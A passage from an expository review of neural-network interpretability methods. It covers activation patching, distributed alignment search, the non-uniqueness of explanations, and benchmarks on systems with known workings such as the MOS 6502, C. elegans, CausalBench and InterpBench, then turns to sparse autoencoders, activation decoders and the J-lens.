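| Base, P false and Q true | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source, both true | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Base with H1 from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Base with Y1 from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The network answers "false", contrary to the hypothesis's prediction, only because the patch used the wrong coordinates. The weights rotate the input by 20 degrees. Undoing that rotation gives Y1 = 0.94 × H1 + 0.34 × H2, which equals x1, and a matching Y2, which equals x2. Copying Y1 from the source, leaving Y2 unchanged and converting back to H1 and H2 gives the values in the last row, and the network then answers "true" as predicted. An experimenter who patched only single neurons would have wrongly rejected the correct model.

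In a real network, nobody knows the rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, finds one by training. The experimenter leaves the network's weights unchanged and starts with an arbitrary rotation of one layer's activations. For each pair of inputs, the program rotates both sets of activations, copies a few of the rotated coordinates from the source run into the base run, rotates back and completes the run. It then compares the output with the high-level model's prediction and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error. The final score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's.

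Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They found a rotation with 100% accuracy for a high-level model that first works out whether the objects in each pair match and then compares the two answers.

They also reached 100% with a language model that predicted whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, as with "dog" and "mammal". The high-level model had one variable for whether the first word implies the second. But the activations that matched this variable could be split into separate representations of the two words. The network had stored both words together and had not yet computed the relation between them. The activations in the equality task could not be split this way, but the scores did not reveal this difference because both alignments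 scored perfectly.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether interpretability researchers' tests could single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list the candidate explanations and test each one.

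Researchers searched a neural network that computes XOR for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed. They found 85 that worked perfectly. They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron in it a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched the neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

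They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry its intermediate values. There are 56 ways to build XOR from simple gates within the depth they allowed. They tried only two and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each of the two.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

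The totals partly overstate the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, so apart from some added noise, an alignment can be tested on only 16 pairs of inputs. A language model's behaviour gives far more opportunities to prove an explanation wrong. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, although both can be true. In the four-variable chain used earlier to explain patching, for example, H1 and H2 each scored 1 because the same information passed through both. Perfect scores for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss.

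Méloux and colleagues already had every weight and could compute every activation, so more recording would not have helped, but a stricter test might have. Interchange intervention accuracy depends only on the network's output, and they note that the full theory of causal abstraction also requires an explanation to account for the network's internal states. An experimenter could record the later activations in each patched run and compare them with the values each algorithm predicts. This could rule out some explanations that predict the output correctly.

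Whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Someone who only wants to control the network may be content with any explanation that works. Méloux and colleagues mention that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities and predict the same results. These formulations agree in every situation, whereas two explanations of a network are known to agree only on the inputs and interventions that somebody has tried.

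### Alignments flexible enough to fit anything

Distributed alignment search considers only rotations, but a network might encode some variables in a more complicated way that a nonlinear alignment could capture. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment is unrestricted, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it, under conditions they consider reasonable. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, and that every possible output can be produced by some set of activations in each layer. A sufficiently flexible alignment can then work like a lookup table, identifying the two inputs in a patching experiment from their activations and putting the patched run into whatever state gives the required answer.

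Philosophers faced a similar problem decades ago. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount early proposals that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too permissive and that they needed stricter criteria.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such alignments can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm they tried to match to the models has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With nonlinear alignments, it matched models with random weights in 100% of swaps, even though those models could not do the task. The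 theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

Two further results suggest ways to catch a false match. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the alignment's training data, so the alignment had learned facts about particular names. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of rotations rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible nonlinear alignment scored nearly 100% from the start of training. Sutter and colleagues read this difference as mild support for simple encodings, but say they cannot formally justify that intuition. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

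Restricting the alignment does not remove the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron, similar to the copied unit, added to a language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but it has no outgoing weights, so it cannot affect anything. The model also has a direction in its activations that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

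Suppose the gender neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" then gives (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1). An alignment that rotates these values by 45 degrees produces, up to scale, their sum and their difference (gender minus number). The sum is −3 for the man and 1 for the woman. If the experimenter copies the woman's sum into the man's run and keeps the man's difference of −1, the values become (0, 1). The number direction is now plural, so the model continues with "are". The swap makes the model appear to use the subject's gender to choose the verb, which it never does.

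Sutter and colleagues found such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear alignments only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a correct explanation must match the model under intervention, but that matching is not sufficient to show the explanation is correct.

The mistake is easy to expose in the invented example, because the gender neuron has no outgoing weights and changing it alone leaves the verb unchanged. The weights are harder to use in a real network, where directions are rarely so completely disconnected, but an experimenter can still change each direction separately. A recording would also show that the swap left the gender neuron at 0, a value that neither "man" nor "woman" produces, which an experimenter who looked only at the verb would miss.

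## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

A perfect score under intervention does not show that an explanation is correct, so researchers need to test their methods on systems where they can check the explanation against known workings. They know exactly how an old microprocessor works, and the same is true of small transformers built around a chosen circuit. Worms and human cells are only partly understood, but biologists have perturbed and recorded both on a large scale.

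### Every transistor in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, as if it were a brain. Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. Its arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard analyses of brain data would reveal this organisation if the data were perfect.

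Another team had already photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring. A simulator built from this reconstruction gives the state of all 3,510 transistors at every step, or about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played the games, so the recordings show the chip starting them up.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled the transistors in a simulated MOS 6502 chip one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each of three video games still drew its first frame.

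| Result of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, not 3,510.) Some of the 186 belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that only one of the games happened to use, but a neuroscientist might conclude that they are "Donkey Kong transistors".

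The other analyses used the wiring or the recordings.

| Analysis | What it returned | What is true of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that respond strongly to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
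| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs, strong ones across the group | Simple interactions between transistors produce this pattern |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps predict another's future | In Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator on the other registers | The accumulator does affect them |
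| Reducing the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six signals | Signals that follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | Both signals exist, but they do not explain how the chip processes information |

The reduction to six signals is the closest of these to high-bandwidth measurement, and it did find real variables. But Jonas and Kording chose the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They recognised the signals by comparing them with 25 they already knew, so someone without that list would not have been able to label them.

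None of the analyses recovered the chip's organisation, partly because they return flat lists of groups, correlations or signals, while the chip is built in levels. The games were also a poor choice of input, since starting one involves many computations at once. Jonas and Kording say that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had controlled which code the chip was running, for example by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. They add that a better theory would have helped, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), He, Achterberg and colleagues similarly argue for studying what a system does and what algorithm it uses, alongside its physical parts.

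Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains are noisier, more redundant and more parallel than processors, that a neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and that evolution works differently from a team of engineers. But they argue that brains, like processors, contain modules that switch between roles, and that a method should work on a simple processor before anyone relies on it for a brain.

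A trained language model is deterministic and completely accessible, like the simulated chip, but in other ways it is more like the brain. Nobody designed its parts, and each neuron in GPT-2 small takes 768 numbers as input, whereas a transistor has only three terminals. Training may also spread a computation over many neurons, so that disabling one has little effect. We therefore can't infer much about neurons in a language model from the proportion of transistors that the games needed.

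Researchers who study language models can also avoid two weaknesses of the chip study by choosing inputs that isolate one computation, as with the prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and by recording activity throughout the network after each intervention. Jonas and Kording kept only one bit per game for each disabled transistor, although their simulator could have shown the effect on all the others. They provided good evidence that complete recordings and standard analyses are not enough, but they did not test wide recording combined with intervention.

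### Stimulating one neuron and recording the rest

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues studied a small roundworm whose wiring biologists had already mapped. They used light to activate one neuron at a time and recorded calcium levels, which indicate activity, in the other neurons in the head. They recorded from 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each, stimulating a neuron every 30 seconds.

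The resulting atlas covers 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them, or 6%, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. For many of the other pairs, there was too little evidence to tell whether the neurons were connected.

The wiring predicted these responses poorly. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other, but a large fraction of directly connected pairs showed no effect. Signals can also travel through intermediate neurons, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network, using the wiring for the strength of each connection and gene activity for its sign. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have larger measured ones, but across all pairs the simulation predicted the size of the responses less accurately than using the average response for every pair would have (R²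 below 0). Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding connections, improved the agreement but left it poor.

The wiring diagram mispredicts some responses partly because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that diffuse through the surrounding fluid, which the diagram does not show. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, and the wiring predicted their responses somewhat better. They found 53 pairs of neurons in which one affected the other in normal worms but not in the mutants. A neuron called RID, for example, activated three types of neuron that the simulation based on the wiring predicted would not respond.

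A simulation based on the atlas of measured responses predicted the correlations in the worm's spontaneous neural activity better than the synapse counts or the wiring-based simulation did. Perturbing each neuron and recording the others therefore captured something about the system's normal behaviour, even though the animals were immobilised and came from an engineered strain that is less active than ordinary worms.

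The wiring diagram's failure does not extend to a language model, because the weights give the exact strength and sign of every connection and no signal travels outside those connections. The network also responds the same way every time it is run on the same input, whereas the worms' responses varied between trials and between animals.

Like activation patching, the atlas measures only total effects. If stimulating neuron A activates neuron C, the signal may have travelled directly or through other neurons. Stimulating neurons one at a time also misses effects that require two of them to change together, which Randi and colleagues leave for future experiments.

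A similar atlas of GPT-2 small would be far larger. The model has 66 pairs of layers with 3,072 neurons in each layer, so at a single token position the number of pairs in which one neuron could affect another is

66 × 3,072 × 3,072 = 622,854,144

An experimenter could measure the effect of each neuron on every neuron in later layers with 33,792 patched runs, one for each neuron outside the last layer. The resulting 623 million measurements would apply only to one prompt and one choice of replacement values, and somebody would still have to derive a smaller model from them.

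### Hundreds of perturbed genes

Causal discovery algorithms are designed to separate direct effects from indirect ones, and in theory interventions should make this easier. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) tested this on two sets of experiments in which biologists had suppressed one gene per cell and measured the activity of the others. Each set contains about 163,000 cells, including roughly 11,000 with no gene suppressed. The experiments targeted 622 genes in one cell line and 383 in the other.

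Algorithms with access to the interventions did no better overall than those that used only undisturbed cells. The clearest evidence is that GIES, a version of the standard causal discovery algorithm GES that also uses interventions, did not outperform GES on either dataset. In the combined rankings, a simple method that used no interventions came first on each dataset, although DCDI-G, an interventional method, came second on one and third on the other.

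Most of the algorithms could not handle all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues divided the genes into groups, ran the algorithms on each group and combined the results. This can introduce hidden confounders, because a gene in one group may affect two genes in another. More data helped surprisingly little. When they used all the cells instead of 25% of them, only DCDI-G improved by at least 10% on both datasets. No method improved that much on both when they made the same increase in the number of perturbed genes.

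These scores are hard to interpret because nobody knows the true network of interactions in either cell line. Chevalley and colleagues compared the predicted links with biological databases, which are biased towards well-studied genes. They also checked whether suppressing gene A changed the expression of gene B in cells held back from the algorithms. That test does not show whether A affects B directly.

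*The CausalBench Challenge* (Chevalley et al., 2025) reports that the winning methods in a public contest that followed improved significantly on these results. One of the best performers on the benchmark is a simple method that uses interventions. It ranks pairs by how much the average activity of B changes when A is suppressed. The scoring favours this method because it measures in one set of cells almost exactly what the test measures in another. Its success shows that the effects of interventions are repeatable, but not that it has found the direct connections.

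Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, avoided this problem by also simulating gene networks, so that they knew every true link. They scored each method by

F = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

where P is the share of predicted links that are real and R is the share of real links that the method finds. The formula gives more weight to P, and a perfect score is 1. In simulations with 10 genes and no measurement noise, the results were as follows.

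| Method | Uses interventions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AVICI | Yes | 0.92 |
| DCDI | Yes | 0.90 |
| Mean Difference (the simple ranking described above) | Yes | 0.80 |
| GIES | Yes | 0.76 |
| GRNBoost2 | No | 0.53 |

Here interventions helped, as the theory predicts. But with 40 genes, in networks with a different structure, GIES scored only 0.30, and DCDI failed to finish within 48 hours on networks of more than 50 genes. On real data from melanoma cells, Sprengel and Velten found all the methods unreliable, and they name noise and the difficulty of handling many genes as limiting factors. Newer methods can handle larger networks. In *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure*, Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues (2025) inferred a network of 788 genes, though again without a known network to compare it with.

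Biologists have also tried using model predictions in place of missing experiments, with conflicting results. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports that after predicted perturbations were added to real data, a smaller share of the pairs that an algorithm left unconnected had real effects. Alwani and Wang, in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, fed the predictions of four other models to four causal discovery algorithms and concluded that such predictions make it harder to recover the network.

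Noise, feedback loops and unrecorded causes are less of a problem in a language model, where a researcher can run any missing experiment. The number of variables is a much greater problem, since GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons and some of these algorithms failed at 50 or 80 genes. Removing the noise does not make the algorithms work either, because many of their tests depend on it.

CausalBench also poses a different task from interpreting a language model. Biologists already know that the variables they care about are genes, and they want to find the connections between them. In a language model, the architecture and weights give the connections between neurons, but researchers do not know which combinations of activations to treat as variables. A method could score perfectly on CausalBench without being able to identify those combinations.

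### Transformers built around a known circuit

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that converts short programs, written in a language called RASP, directly into the weights of a transformer, so the transformer's algorithm is known in advance. Researchers can then check whether an interpretability method finds the components that carry out the program. However, most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, and each feature has a separate direction, so a method that works there may fail on a trained network.

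In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary-looking transformers to follow known programs. They started from an existing technique that assigns each step of the program to a component of the network. During training, the technique copies activations from one run into another, makes the corresponding change in the program, and adjusts the network's weights until the two outputs agree.

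Gupta and colleagues found that a network could pass this test while components outside the intended circuit still affected its output. Suppose the program is 3x + 2 and the network computes A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = x, then outputs A + B − C, which always equals 3x + 2. If x is 1 and we replace A with its value from a run where x is 2, the output changes from 5 to 8, as it should. But replacing only B with its value from that run changes the output from 5 to 6, although B should have no effect. To prevent this, the researchers also swapped activations in components outside the circuit and penalised the network if its output changed.

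Of the collection's 86 models, 85 follow Tracr programs. The other follows a simplified circuit for working out who received something in a sentence, similar to the earlier example about Juana and Kristi. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the Tracr-based models to compare five methods for finding which connections between components belong to a model's circuit. They scored each method by how well it ranked connections in the circuit above those outside it.

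| Method | How it selects connections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Intervenes on connections one at a time | Best, jointly with integrated gradients |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates the effect of patching each connection from gradients at several points | No significant difference from ACDC |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | Trains a mask that switches connections off | Close third |
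| Subnetwork probing on components | Trains a mask that switches whole components off | Clearly worse than ACDC |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates the effect of patching each connection from a single gradient | Poor |

ACDC did better than subnetwork probing applied to components, with a p-value of about 0.0004 and an effect size of 0.74. That effect size means a randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found no clear difference between the two methods.

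The results for attribution patching matter most for high-bandwidth measurement, because the method estimates the effects of all the connections at once, instead of intervening on each separately. A single gradient can miss a large effect. In the earlier unit max(0, A − 5), raising A from 1 to 8 raises the output by 3, but the gradient at 1 is 0. Integrated gradients instead average the gradient from A = 1 to A = 8. The gradient is 0 up to 5 and 1 after that, so the average is 3/7, and multiplying by the change of 7 gives the correct effect, 3.

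On these models, a wide approximation did about as well as interventions on one connection at a time. Gupta and colleagues say it is "as good as" ACDC, which is slightly too strong, because finding no significant difference on 16 models does not show that there is none. The ranking may also depend on how they trained the models. They found unusually small gradients, possibly because they had trained each network until it passed every swap in the validation data, and small gradients could have put plain attribution patching and subnetwork probing at a disadvantage.

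The known circuits are not quite certain either. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only components in the circuit affected the output, but when they set activations to zero, components outside it did too. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. A component may never produce a zero in normal use.

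All the models are very small, and each performs only one task. The largest described has six layers, each with four attention heads, and a residual stream of 64 numbers. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on such simple models will not give faithful results on a large one. That seems reasonable unless the small gradients contributed to the failure. Success is less informative because a large language model uses the same components for many tasks, so researchers also need comparisons on ordinary language models, such as the MIB benchmark.

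The benchmark also supplies the variables in advance, since every step of a program corresponds to an attention head or an MLP layer. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, because the models have too few features for a meaningful comparison. They suggest training future models to carry out each step using a set of directions within a layer. Researchers could then check whether sparse autoencoders or distributed alignment search find those directions.

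## Recording many activations and looking for structure

Because nobody knows in advance which variables to look for in an ordinary language model, many researchers record its activations on a large amount of text and search the activations for patterns. The simplest approach is to describe each neuron separately. Researchers also look for directions that involve many neurons, or train a second network to turn activations into words.

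### A description for every neuron

In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL (48 layers of 6,400). As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recounts, GPT-4 received five 64-token excerpts on which a neuron was especially active and wrote a short description of what activated it. In a separate step, GPT-4 used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of new text. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so a perfect description would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

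OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that more than 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and most of the well-described neurons were "not very interesting". The method worked less well on larger models.

Even a high score can go to a wrong description. A blog post from EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose "stop" appears five times in 100 tokens, four of them after one of those words. The description "the word stop" then predicts activity on five tokens and is right about four. If we treat activity as simply on or off, the correlation is

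(4 × 95 − 1 × 0) / √(5 × 95 × 4 × 96) = 0.89

This is well above 0.8, although the description leaves out the condition that makes the feature distinctive.

The descriptions also cover only a neuron's inputs. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might make a capital letter more likely to come next or help to count sentences, and the description would be the same either way.

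OpenAI compared its scores with a more compute-intensive measure based on interventions, which set a neuron to a chosen value and recorded the change in the model's output. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, the original score was a reasonable substitute. However, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that even the most confident of the same descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal effect. It tested each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to some concept, and that the concept affects the model's behaviour through that neuron. This test is stricter, since a concept may depend on many neurons together and hardly change when an experimenter alters one.

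Later methods produce better descriptions. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a more recent open model. They generated several descriptions of a neuron from different excerpts, then trained a small model on the ones that scored best. The results were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. But those measures have problems too, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to how researchers set up the pipeline.

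*NeuronScope* (2026) uses a group of language-model agents to describe neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The agents propose broad descriptions, split them into separate meanings and refine each one against the neuron's activations. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) also discusses MAIA, an agent that proposes its own experiments on a neuron instead of working from a fixed set of excerpts. But even a complete list of a neuron's meanings would not show which neurons work together.

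### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The superposition hypothesis is the idea, mentioned earlier, that networks represent more features than they have neurons. If x is a list of n activations from one layer, the hypothesis is that

x = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + … + a_m f_m

Each f_j is a fixed direction, and a_j is the strength of that feature on the current input. The number of features m is much larger than n, but almost all the strengths are zero on any one input.

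A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions from recordings of x alone. It is a small network with two parts:

- Encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
- Decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z has one entry per feature in the dictionary, and each column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ × (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_m)

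The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity in the dictionary, with λ setting the balance between them.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and a dictionary has three features, which respond to French places, computer code and the past tense. Their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Let the encoder use the same three directions, and let all the constants b be zero.

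| What the text contains | x | Encoder before ReLU | z | x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense at strength 5 | (−3, −4) | (−3, −4, 5) | (0, 0, 5) | (−3, −4) |
| Past tense at 5, French places at 2 | (−1, −4) | (−1, −4, 3.8) | (0, 0, 3.8) | (−2.28, −3.04) |

In the first row, the autoencoder recovers the past tense exactly, even though both activations are nonzero and neither neuron alone represents the past tense. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. In the second row, it misses French places entirely and underestimates the past tense, for a loss of 2.56 + 0.38 = 2.94. The features interfere because their directions overlap. A layer with thousands of activations can fit a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so several features can be active at once with much less interference.

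Real dictionaries are far larger. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for one layer of Llama-3-8B, each 32 times the number of activations. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4, with 16 million features, and Anthropic's for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 34 million, are among the largest that developers have described. Both date from 2024.

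A good reconstruction does not prove that the dictionary contains the right features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which the superposition hypothesis was true by construction. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated each example by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four types of autoencoder, each with a dictionary of exactly 3,200 features.

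When every feature was equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK, for example, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because TopK keeps a fixed number of features active on every example, here 20, which left less room for alternative solutions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

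These autoencoders had an easier task than they would on a language model, where nobody knows how many features there are or how many are active at a time. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike real ones. The autoencoders missed the rare features, which is a particular problem for anyone hoping to find a rare but dangerous mechanism.

### Decoders that put activations into words

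A sparse autoencoder returns a list of numbered features that somebody must still interpret. One can instead train a decoder to produce text from an activation. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) defines the information in an activation by the set of inputs that produce nearly the same activation. If "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" give the same activation at some point in a model, while sentences about other people give different ones, the activation encodes that the subject is John but nothing about his leave or his dog.

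For an activation z, the set contains every input x whose activation f(x) lies within a distance ε of z. There are too many possible inputs to check them all, so Huang and colleagues trained a small transformer, the decoder, to generate likely members. They ran the original model on many texts, saved its activations, and trained the decoder to reproduce each text from its activation. To interpret a new activation, they had the decoder generate texts from it, with some added randomness for variety.

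Researchers could then run each generated text through the original model and measure how close its activation came to z. This catches texts that do not belong in the set, but not members that the decoder never generates. Missing members could make an activation seem to hold more information than it does. Huang and colleagues checked for them in one study by listing the possible inputs. Researchers also have to choose ε and the measure of distance, and a larger ε hides finer distinctions.

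One test used a two-layer transformer that counted how often a chosen letter appeared in a string. Before the first MLP layer, the activation at the chosen letter encoded the letter's identity clearly but its count only roughly. After that layer, the activations for strings with different counts were much further apart. In the next layer, attention copied the count to the final position and mostly dropped the letter's identity, which the model no longer needed.

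These observations suggested a mechanism, which Huang and colleagues tested by activation patching. Patching the first layer's attention output at the chosen letter accounted for the whole change in the model's answer, and so did patching the second layer's attention output at the final position. After either patch, adding the other had almost no further effect, as expected if the first layer's output affects the answer through the second layer's. They also applied the decoder to a known circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, and their results agreed with the earlier analysis, which had needed several specialised methods.

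LatentQA and Activation Oracles decode activations more flexibly, by training a language model to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. Researchers know the contents of the prompts used for training, so they can check the answers to those examples. They cannot do this for the questions of most interest, because nobody knows the right answers. A natural language autoencoder offers a partial substitute for this check. One model describes an activation in text, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries the information in the activation, though the two models could come to use words in ways that mislead a human reader.

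### Reading the words a model could produce

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues recorded the residual stream of several Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 25 evenly spaced depths. They translated the recordings into words with a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which needs no separate decoder network.

The J-lens estimates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer. For each layer ℓ, they computed

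J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or any later one. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a recorded activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would tend to make more likely, now or later, across many contexts.

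The averaging matters because an activation can affect a word in one context and not in another. If a small change raises the score of "spider" by 2 per unit in half the contexts and has no effect in the rest, the average is 1. The J-lens is causal in origin because it uses gradients, but applying it to a prompt requires only a recording. Its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model. It is also limited to concepts that have their own token, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases.

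For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and left everything else unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 prompts of this kind, a swap produced the answer matching the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "ant" direction might already contain some "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves, and found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth. The model therefore seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8".

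Replacing "France" with "China" also changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in directions that the J-lens does not find.

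Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for conscious thought, in which a few items become available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the models have experiences. The comparison goes further than is needed to explain the interventions' results, but outsiders can check the basic readings. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a commentary by an outside author, reproduces a small example on an open model.

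A method that looks for the largest patterns in recorded activations could easily miss the part that most affects the model's answer. For another set of two-step prompts, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each unspoken concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it, without using the J-lens. They split each direction into a part made from J-lens directions, which typically held 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also held the relevant J-lens directions at their original values, swapping the remainder worked in only 6% of trials.

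### Structure in the network or in its data

Autoencoders and decoders learn from activations on real text, so the structure they find may come from the text rather than from the network's computation. Lucius Bushnaq raised this problem in the dialogue by Greenblatt and colleagues, using the example of a network that draws animals on request. Its first half turns the request into 50 quantities, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its second half draws the animal from them. A sparse autoencoder trained on the second half might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant" because users ask for those animals, although the drawing algorithm uses only the 50 quantities. Someone who set those quantities by hand could get a drawing of a unicorn, for which the autoencoder might have no feature.

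The commenter nostalgebraist replied that language models differ from this network because they perform a huge number of tasks but need only a few at a time. Listing a separate set of quantities for every task would take far more quantities than the layer has activations, and they would be sparse because most tasks are irrelevant to any given text. A dictionary of limited size might then keep the 50 quantities for drawing animals, because it would have no room for a separate entry for each of 1,000 animals.

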